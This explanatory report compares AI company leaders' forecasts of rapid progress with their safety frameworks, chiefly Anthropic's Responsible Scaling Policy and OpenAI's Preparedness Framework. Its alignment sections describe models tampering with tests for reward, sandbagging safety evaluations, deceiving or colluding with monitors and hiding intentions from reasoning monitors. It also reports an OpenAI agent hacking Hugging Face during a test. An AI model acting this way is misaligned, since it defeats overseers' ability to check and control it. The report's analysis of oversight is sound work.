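# AI Company Leaders' Forecasts of Rapid Progress and Their Companies' Safety Programmes

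## What the companies forecast and what their safety programmes contain

Leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast that AI will soon compress decades of ordinary scientific progress into a few years. The same companies employ researchers to keep AI under control and publish rules for handling models that could cause a catastrophe.

In October 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, updated its safety policy days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a forecast of rapid progress. His essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicted that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He expected the results to include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's and a doubling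 of the human lifespan. A blogger quoted the essay's central prediction on 12 October in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). On 15 October, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explained how the company would manage "potential catastrophic risks" from its own models and repeated a promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards.

Amodei forecast that most diseases would be defeated within a decade of powerful AI arriving. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If it arrived in 2026, the medical results would come between about 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after he wrote. He described his predictions as guesses about a world in which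 everything goes right.

### The leaders, their warning of 2023 and the documents

Three other companies make similar pairs of statements. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed a warning before the optimistic essays appeared. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zuckerberg did not sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.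 Yann LeCun, who then worked at Meta, did not sign either, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, although the two researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him were at the top of the list.

Amodei's essay followed the statement by more than sixteen months and Altman's by about two years. That order makes it hard to argue that these leaders took up the subject of catastrophe only to balance the promises in their essays. Signing cost them little, however, since the sentence names no measure, no deadline and nobody responsible. Commitments that a reader can hold a company to appear in the longer documents:

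- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its first Frontier Safety Framework.
- October 2024: Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, followed on 15 October by Anthropic's updated policy.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, its rules on dangerous capabilities.
- June 2025: Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, writes that humanity is close to building superintelligence.
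- 30 July 2025: Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter in which Zuckerberg calls superintelligence "now in sight".
- 8 April 2026: Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaces its earlier Frontier AI Framework.
- 17 April 2026: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1.
- 18 November 2026: OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), on its safeguards from training to release.
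- 30 November 2026: OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on superintelligence.

In a 2025 essay, Amodei also set a deadline for interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. In early 2026 he published a warning essay, and Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, the promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards were not ready. Most recently, he proposed legislation on the pace of AI development. He presented the proposals a few hours before OpenAI's post of 30 November, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report citing TechCrunch.

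### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Fortune (2025) gave a similar definition in its coverage of Zuckerberg's announcement but called the term vague. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" is more exact and perhaps sets a lower threshold, since a system could be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields without far exceeding human ability. The leaders are therefore not always forecasting the same milestone, so comparisons of their dates are only rough.

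All of them need to solve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check its work. Altman defines it more strictly, as a robust guarantee that AI systems will "learn and act towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, whose algorithm has become extremely good at keeping a person scrolling by exploiting short-term impulses against that person's long-term preferences.

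Developers train an AI model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than by programming its goals directly. The score is only a proxy for what they want. A model rewarded whenever its software passes a set of tests may learn to write sound software or to tamper with the tests, and it gets the same score either way. A person who reads the code can catch the tampering, but this gets harder as the work becomes longer and more specialised, and it may become impossible once the model is better at the job than anyone checking it.

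A capable model might also behave differently when tested. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists two forms of this for further research. One is sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a safety test. The other is undermining safeguards, which could mean deceiving its overseers, colluding with the AI systems that monitor it, or planting weaknesses in the code that protects against it.

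No company claims to have solved the alignment problem. Altman's essay lists "solve the alignment problem" as the first step of a plan, and that step is still to come. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (computing environments with no way out to other systems). It rebuilt this setup after an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the hack happened during a test. CNA also reported that OpenAI conceded in late October that its current models do not yet fully follow its published description of how they should behave.

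Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's post of 30 November that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Monitoring depends partly on what a model writes down while it reasons. A monitor can catch a model that writes that it intends to cheat, but has less evidence if the model leaves the intention out. They gave no figures for the trend and used it to argue for common standards that would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the claim deserves some caution. The admission that alignment is unfinished is easier to believe, because a company that sells these models gains little by making it. Altman and Brockman added that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

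### How a risk framework works

A company's safety programme consists of alignment research, which aims to make models trustworthy, and a risk framework for the meantime, which sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework, including all four discussed here. The frameworks' central shared feature is the capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

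Suppose, for example, that a company worries someone could use its model to black out a city. It sets a threshold, which the model crosses if it can break into a typical power company's control system and switch off the supply without human help. Engineers build a copy of such a system, disconnected from the real grid, and let the model attack it a hundred times. The company decides beforehand that five successes will count as crossing the threshold. Last year's model failed every time, but the new one succeeds nine times. The company must now tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), block requests that look like attacks on infrastructure, and monitor how customers use the product. It does not release the model until these safeguards work.

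OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a model needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level would bring a new kind of threat without a ready precedent, and it needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, within seventeen months of publishing the framework, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

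Errors are possible at every stage of the procedure. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models "a nascent science" in its framework, and it has no fixed set of tests for all its models. A model may also score low only because the testers failed to bring out its full ability. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that its models might have done slightly better on some of its own tests with standard techniques, although it judged that they were still well short of the thresholds. If OpenAI suspects that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, its framework calls for a test method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

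Each company assesses its own safety work. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to release a model.

Companies can also revise their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Meta's new framework, released in April 2026, added loss of control to the risks the company evaluates. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face incident. Revisions can be justified because, as Anthropic pointed out in 2024, the speed of progress makes it hard to anticipate which measures future systems will need.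 But a company that can rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it has made a weaker promise than the wording suggests, so readers need to check what each revision adds and removes.

### Three questions for each case

A forecast of rapid progress beside a safety commitment by the same company raises three questions:

1. Can the forecast and the safety claim both be true?
2. Does the safety work fit into the time the forecast leaves?
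3. Did the company keep to its plan when that became costly?

A company's forecasts and its safety warnings are often easy to reconcile, because the same ability can be used for good or harm. OpenAI's framework tracks biological capabilities because they can lead to cures but can also make biological weapons easier to produce. The company in the invented example could truthfully say both that its model will run power networks more cheaply and that it could shut one down. Amodei's forecast itself acknowledges the dangers, since he describes what happens if they do not derail everything.

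A company's forecast and its safety plan can be consistent with each other, and the plan can still fail. Suppose a company expects to have a model that can hack power grids next spring, but needs two years to build the monitoring. Both statements can be true, but the safeguards will be late unless the company holds the model back or finds a way to speed up the safety work. The real forecasts leave little time. Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was two years after his essay, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so outsiders can seldom determine whether the safety work will be finished in time. They can, however, compare a company's forecast dates with any milestones it has published for its safety research, and note where there are none.

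A safety promise is tested only when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's 2024 promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards was easy to keep while its models stayed below the thresholds, but becomes harder when a model is ready, the safeguards are not, and a competitor is about to release. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for that level. A company could keep such a promise and still run out of time if alignment takes longer than its forecasts allow, or it could have enough time but drop the promise because a rival moved first. The evidence on how companies act under this pressure comes largely from the companies themselves. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating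 its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost", but they did not say how large the cost was.

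## Anthropic in October 2024: "Machines of Loving Grace" and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Amodei wrote the October 2024 forecast, "Machines of Loving Grace", and under Anthropic's revised safety policy he is one of the two people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### From more intelligence to faster medicine

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than Nobel laureates and can work unsupervised in millions of copies. It would have every tool a remote worker has, including a keyboard and internet access. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory robots or tell human staff which experiment to run next. It would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

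A million researchers working at ten times human speed ought, on a naive calculation, to finish science almost overnight. Amodei rejects that conclusion. He also rejects the opposite view, that extra intelligence would add little because missing data and social habits already set the pace. His way between the two comes from economics, where the marginal return to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings while the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. Amodei asks what would run short in the same way once intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five things:

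- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and people answer messages at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would face the same shortage.
- Intrinsic complexity. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so a vast increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
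- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments hold back inventions that work technically. Nuclear power is one of his examples.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Only the last of these is absolute. The others loosen with time because intelligence can be used to reduce them, for instance by developing cell cultures that replace live-animal experiments. Amodei therefore expects bottlenecks to slow powerful AI at first, and expects it to get around more and more of them later.

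He bases his figure for biology on an estimate that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most of them are methods for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing. He thinks a shortage of talent limits their number, because the same few scientists make them repeatedly, often in small projects that nobody thought promising, and many could have come years earlier. That pattern would be surprising if slow experiments or lack of money were the main obstacle. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and at ten times the current rate, 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 10.

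Amodei's best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could turn it into a general editing tool. A million tireless readers of the scientific literature might have closed much of that gap. They could not have skipped the long work that followed, of aiming the tool at particular types of cell and stopping it from cutting the wrong gene, because that work happens in living tissue. The example is good evidence that biologists overlook connections for decades, but weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up. Some of those 25 years may have gone into gathering data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself names, and people remember CRISPR better than the equally promising ideas that laboratories tested and discarded.

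Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in biology in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, a speed-up of a hundredfold or more. These views are consistent because some delays are fixed but many projects can run in parallel. For example, a treatment that needs four year-long rounds of experiments, each building on the last, takes four years however many copies of the AI work on it. With enough laboratories, though, ten thousand such projects can run at once, so there are few results in the first years and many after that.

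### Clinical trials as a test of the argument

Trials on human patients seem to be the limit most likely to make the forecast wrong. They take years, and regulators add to the delay. Amodei agrees that much of the bureaucracy is unnecessary, but he attributes most of the slowness to the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, and researchers need a very large trial to distinguish that benefit from chance. (Detecting an effect half the size takes about four times as many patients.) A very effective drug's benefit is clear sooner. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He allows about a year per drug and "a few tries", which fits within five to ten years.

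The vaccines are a favourable case, though, because many people catch the disease within months in a pandemic, so a trial soon shows whether a vaccine works. Testing a drug that prevents Alzheimer's takes much longer, however good the drug is, because researchers must give it to healthy people and wait to see who falls ill. Amodei admits this difficulty for ageing, which plays out over decades. He hopes for biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that would show within months whether a treatment is slowing the process. He adds in a footnote that human lifespan might double within his forecast period without anyone yet being able to know it. His argument is therefore strongest for diseases that show quickly whether a treatment works, while for slow diseases it depends on a further invention that nobody has made.

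### Everything that has to go right

Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists, and his forecast applies only if "everything goes right". He sets aside when powerful AI will arrive and gives no probability that things will go right. Neither a late arrival nor a catastrophe would therefore refute the forecast.

He acknowledges the exclusion and gives four reasons for usually writing about the risks instead. He argues that market forces will bring most of the benefits anyway, while deliberate effort can change the risks, so working on them achieves more. He also thinks praise of AI from an AI company sounds like propaganda, and he dislikes leaders who talk as if they were prophets bringing salvation. Finally, he says discussions of a radically better future tend to take on a science-fiction tone that makes people take them less seriously.

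The leverage argument matters most here because it rests on the technology being close to inevitable. Anthropic is one of the market forces that make it so. Amodei also calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, but later parts of his essay don't support this. He is hopeful but not confident about economic growth in poor countries, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. He writes that people will have to fight for those outcomes.

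"Machines of Loving Grace" contains almost nothing on how to make powerful AI safe. Amodei mentions alignment in passing, under the constraints from humans, where he remarks that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. If the AI is unaligned, he adds in brackets, "we're back to talking about risks". Safety directly affects his estimate of a tenfold speed-up, which depends on handing the whole of research to AI, including the choice and direction of experiments, and letting it work far faster than people can follow. If scientists have to check each step because they cannot trust the system, their checking becomes a sixth limiting factor. Amodei does not estimate how much of the speed-up would remain in that case. He is just as brief on AI that builds better AI, which he covers in a footnote and expects to have a smaller effect than readers might imagine. He returned to the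 dangers at length in a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel.

### What Anthropic promised in its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version of the company's risk framework, set out its safety programme in October 2024. The policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level is a stricter set of safeguards, with a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. In its announcement, Anthropic gave chess-playing programs as an example of ASL-1 systems. All the company's models were then at ASL-2.

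Two capability thresholds required safeguards beyond ASL-2. The first was the ability to significantly help a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic measured that help against what the same person could have done with the internet of 2023, enough money and up to a year. The second threshold concerned AI that automates AI research. Anthropic listed cyberattacks as an ability for further study but had not yet set a threshold for them.

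Staff had to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as though it had reached it. They were to test versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, since a thief could remove that training. They had to run a full round of tests after six months of accumulated improvements, or sooner if the model had become notably more capable. Anthropic defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better algorithms.

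The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to show that people trying to misuse the model were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic also had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most disloyal employees, which it expected to require 5 to 10 per cent of its workforce. The standard did not cover governments that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company reasoned that further tests should confirm that such a model would add little to what these governments could already do.

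Amodei, as chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, a fellow founder and the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decisions. Outsiders could comment but could not stop a release. If the two men chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The board also approved changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust. About once a year an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements had been right.

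For a model that needed ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic set out a sequence of steps:

1. It could use interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to put in place, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network.
2. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the weakness was in security, it would delete the weights.
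3. It would not train another model of equal or greater ability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place, and it would pause any training run that reached that level.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of the policy's 2026 rewrite, describes the old rules as a commitment to pause. The commitment to pause training was narrower than the company's general promise "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, because only missing security required Anthropic to stop a training run. If it could protect a model's weights but not yet prevent misuse, it could keep training the model as long as it did not release it.

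Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total danger. If it lowered its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and make a case to the US government for regulation.

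### The complaint that the wording had become looser

Anthropic itself listed the changes from its 2023 policy. It had doubled the longest interval between full tests from three months to six and dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between a tested model and the danger level. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards, only further evaluation and faster preparation. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, staff would use all the evidence to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's reasons were that testing every three months had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, that particular methods went out of date, and that the science was too immature to justify an exact margin.

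In an online discussion of the announcement, one critic argued that this had taken the substance out of the promise, because the trigger had changed from a test result to the opinion of a chief executive who had every commercial incentive to release. A defender answered that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that he could find nothing allowing the chief executive to declare a model safe on his own, only to reject a safety case made by staff. The critic withdrew both points but kept a narrower objection, that the old policy had at least aimed at objective triggers, such as a model passing half of a set of autonomy tasks, while the new one had written subjective judgement into the rules.

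That narrower point seems right, because outsiders can hardly tell when a company changes a judgement, though they can see when it changes a number. Anthropic can fairly reply that a precise score on a poor test gives false comfort. That explains why it wanted discretion, but doesn't let anyone else check how it used it. The defender also found that the interim measures had no time limit, so a model could in principle stay on sale under them indefinitely. The 2023 policy, by contrast, had called for an inquiry and a change of policy after an emergency of that kind.

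People later disagreed about how binding the promise was meant to be. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic about the 2026 rewrite, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not later undo.

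### The entente strategy and Tegmark's objection

The second plan in Amodei's essay is about speed. He fears that AI will give authoritarian governments much better propaganda and surveillance, so he wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He proposes an "entente strategy", a name taken from the title of a then forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to advanced chips. It would use the lead to achieve military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it, until its rivals did better by joining than by competing. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended in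 the democracies' favour.

Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) came out on 13 October, within days of the essay. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish. He considers the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, a suicide race. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, he concludes that whichever country gets there first will build a machine that nobody controls.

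The argument depends on its middle step, and Tegmark's support for that step is partly his own judgement of the field. He argues that developers mostly train models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. Readers offered sketches of plans, and he replied to one that it contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk, although regulators insist on such numbers for aircraft and nuclear reactors. No AI company met this high standard in 2024, so nobody had demonstrated that AGI could be controlled, though control may still be possible.

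Tegmark proposes that countries push ahead with "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, and hold back AGI until its makers can give a numerical guarantee of safety. He thinks tool AI can deliver nearly all the benefits, and cites the Nobel Prize just awarded to the makers of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He and Amodei disagree about biology as well as China. Amodei admires AlphaFold too, but his tenfold speed-up comes from AI that does everything a biologist does. If Amodei is right, a world limited to narrow tools would give up much of the compressed progress, and waiting the couple of decades that Tegmark accepts would lead to many avoidable deaths. Tegmark's definition also doesn't settle the hardest cases. AlphaFold is clearly a tool, but a general assistant that can write software and plan experiments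 might or might not be one, and calling it controllable assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

The best answer to Tegmark accepts much of his estimate of the danger. Some of his readers pointed out that racing can still be the better choice if the rival will carry on regardless, because holding back then leaves the danger in place and gives any victory to the rival. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. In it, a controlled lead is worth 100 if one's own side has it and 20 if the rival does, a world in which nobody builds AGI is worth 60, and loss of control is worth 0. Each side has an even chance of winning the race, and the risk of losing control is the same whoever builds the system.

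| Risk of losing control | Value of racing | Value of holding back if the rival carries on | Value of holding back if the rival stops | Racing is better if the chance that the rival carries on is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 18 | 60 | 14% |
| 50% | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60% |
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 60 | 93% |

So racing makes sense even at a 90 per cent risk if the rival is nearly certain to continue. The case for racing weakens if haste makes AGI more dangerous. If the risk is 50 per cent in a race and 10 per cent when the rival works alone and unhurried, the figure in the middle row rises from 60 to 71 per cent.

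Tegmark replied, in the discussion under his essay, that the United States and China would each hold back out of self-interest, without a treaty, once their leaders understood what they stood to lose. The invented numbers partly support him. A rival with the same preferences gains from carrying on alone only if it believes the risk is below 40 per cent. If the risk is higher, a well-informed rival stops when its opponent stops, and the answer to Tegmark fails. The answer succeeds if the risk is low, if the rival's leaders wrongly believe that it is, or if neither side can tell whether the other has really stopped. Amodei needs at least one of these conditions to hold, but his essay contains no argument for any of them. It also contains no estimate of the risk of losing control and no discussion of whether the coalition would spend part of its lead on safety work, which would be the most natural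 defence of having a lead.

Tegmark took the argument to a wider public that autumn. According to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024), he called for AI to be regulated like human cloning and bioweapons. He has since extended his criticism to everyone in AI safety who believes that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own side should build it first.

### The forecast and the promise side by side

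The medical forecast is consistent with the policy, which was meant to prevent the dangers that the forecast leaves out. Amodei's forecast period begins when a system exists that outperforms Nobel laureates at programming and works alone for weeks. Such a system would surely have crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research, so Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for it.

The entente strategy is harder to reconcile with the policy. A coalition that has to scale quickly to stay ahead would struggle if a leading developer stopped. The footnote on rivals resolves this conflict by making the promise conditional, since Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a less careful competitor got there first. But a close race makes that likely. The two plans also conflict on security. The entente depends on keeping the technology out of the hands of hostile governments, while the ASL-3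 standard did not require protection against governments that target Anthropic directly. The company expected to need that protection for automated AI research but had not yet written the requirement.

If Amodei's earliest date of 2026 was right, Anthropic had time for only two to four rounds of testing at six-month intervals, depending on whether that meant the start or the end of the year. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in some detail but was still working out which abilities would require ASL-4. The policy mentioned an AI that tries to subvert its operators' goals only as an example of a risk that future revisions might address. For automated AI research, Anthropic expected to require a strong argument that the model was not pursuing goals of its own, but it had not yet given the details. The policy also set no dates by which alignment research should make such an argument possible. In principle,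 a pause could provide any extra time needed, so the policy depended on Anthropic's willingness to pause.

That willingness was still untested, because Anthropic had not yet had to give up a release or a training run to keep its word. In the first review of its own compliance, the company had found small lapses, including a set of evaluations that finished three days late, and to its credit it published them.

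## OpenAI in 2025: "The Gentle Singularity" and the Preparedness Framework

Amodei left open when his years of rapid medical progress would begin. In June 2025 Altman announced that such a period was already under way, writing at the start of *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Two months earlier, OpenAI had revised its risk framework because it believed it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and expected such systems to become capable of severe harm soon. The essay and the framework are therefore consistent about where the technology was heading, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had a plan for aligning these systems in the time that Altman's dates allowed.

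### Fast progress that feels slow

In technology, a singularity is a point at which machines improve so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. Altman gave a timeline for approaching it. Agents that do real cognitive work, above all programming, had arrived in 2025. Systems that work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. In the 2030s, intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant". By 2035, he suggested, people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next. He hedged his predictions for 2026 and 2027 but not his prediction of abundance in the 2030s, even though it is further off and depends on those earlier advances.

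Altman expects several processes to reinforce themselves. AI speeds up AI research, and the money that AI earns pays for more data centres. Robots would add a third loop. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots and chips. Once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about three thousandths of a US cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Robots would have to remove most of the remaining cost, which is for chips, buildings and labour.

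Altman called the singularity gentle for two reasons. First, people get used to new abilities. They marvel that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph and soon ask when it will write a novel. Second, progress is exponential, and an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so people never reach a sudden bend. If a system's ability doubles every year, then at any date it is 32 times what it was five years earlier and one thirty-second of what it will be five years later.

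The mathematics is right, but people do not work twice as fast each time AI ability doubles. While a regulator spends two years writing a rule, AI ability grows fourfold if it doubles yearly, and sixteenfold if it doubles every six months. Altman expects the pace to keep accelerating, which moves the regulator towards the second case. Gradual improvement also crosses fixed limits, such as the point at which a model's work becomes too complex for its overseers to check.

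### A first step without a method, date or test

Altman turned to safety near the end of the essay. He suggested that the best path "might be something like" solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

Altman defined alignment as a robust guarantee that AI systems pursue what people collectively and really want in the long term. A guarantee is stronger than a good record in tests. Pursuing what people want collectively also requires some way to settle disagreements between them, which Altman left to a public conversation that he hoped would start soon. OpenAI has since adopted a narrower aim for its products. CNA reported that under the company's October 2026 guidelines, models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value. A model could do that for every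 customer and still not meet Altman's definition, if what the customers want harms everybody else.

Altman's example of misalignment, the social media feed, also drew criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, his reply to the essay. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, worried most that developers would be unable to give a superintelligence any goal, long-term or short-term. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, answered that Altman's definition covers this, because a developer who cannot instil any goal cannot instil the right one. Ladish is right about the definition, but Lifland's complaint about the example holds. A feed does what its owner wants. Engineers know how to make it serve users better, but companies have commercial reasons not to ask them to. Engineers might not know how to make a superintelligence serve users better,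 even if asked.

Altman did not say how the first step would be done, when it would be finished, what test would show that it was finished, or what would happen if it were late. The order of the steps implies that wide distribution would wait, but the loops in his forecast would continue in the meantime. Investors would keep paying for data centres and researchers would keep using AI to improve AI unless someone stopped them, and Altman did not say who would be responsible for doing so.

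### The plan OpenAI announced in 2023

OpenAI once had a much more definite plan. In July 2023 it formed a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the team, set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", by July 2027. The company thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. On that schedule, the safety work would have finished before superintelligence arrived or, at worst, in the middle of the takeoff.

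Since people can't reliably check the work of a system much cleverer than they are, the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, a system about as capable as a human scientist, and run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align its more capable successors. The hardest task for people would shrink from aligning a superintelligence to aligning one roughly human-level system. OpenAI divided that task into three parts:

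- Training. Other AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult for them alone, and researchers study how a model carries over what it learned from checked tasks to unchecked ones.
- Validation. Automated searches look for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal computations.
- Stress tests. Researchers deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods catch them.

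The last part is a strength because it gives researchers a known problem to find, but it covers only the kinds of misalignment they think to plant. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its assumptions could fail in other ways, for instance if a model learned to detect and undermine its supervision during training.

AI that designs its own successors might speed up alignment research, but Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts see no assurance that alignment would advance as fast as other abilities. OpenAI itself gave a reason for this doubt in 2025, when it wrote that safety is harder to measure than mathematical skill and so harder to optimise. A developer can have a thousand copies of a model solve equations and mark their answers automatically, but it has no answer key for checking their conclusions about whether their successor is honest.

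OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as the company added computing power. For example, if a company had 100 units in 2023 and 1,000 by 2027, the 20 units it had promised would fall from 20 per cent of the total to 2 per cent.

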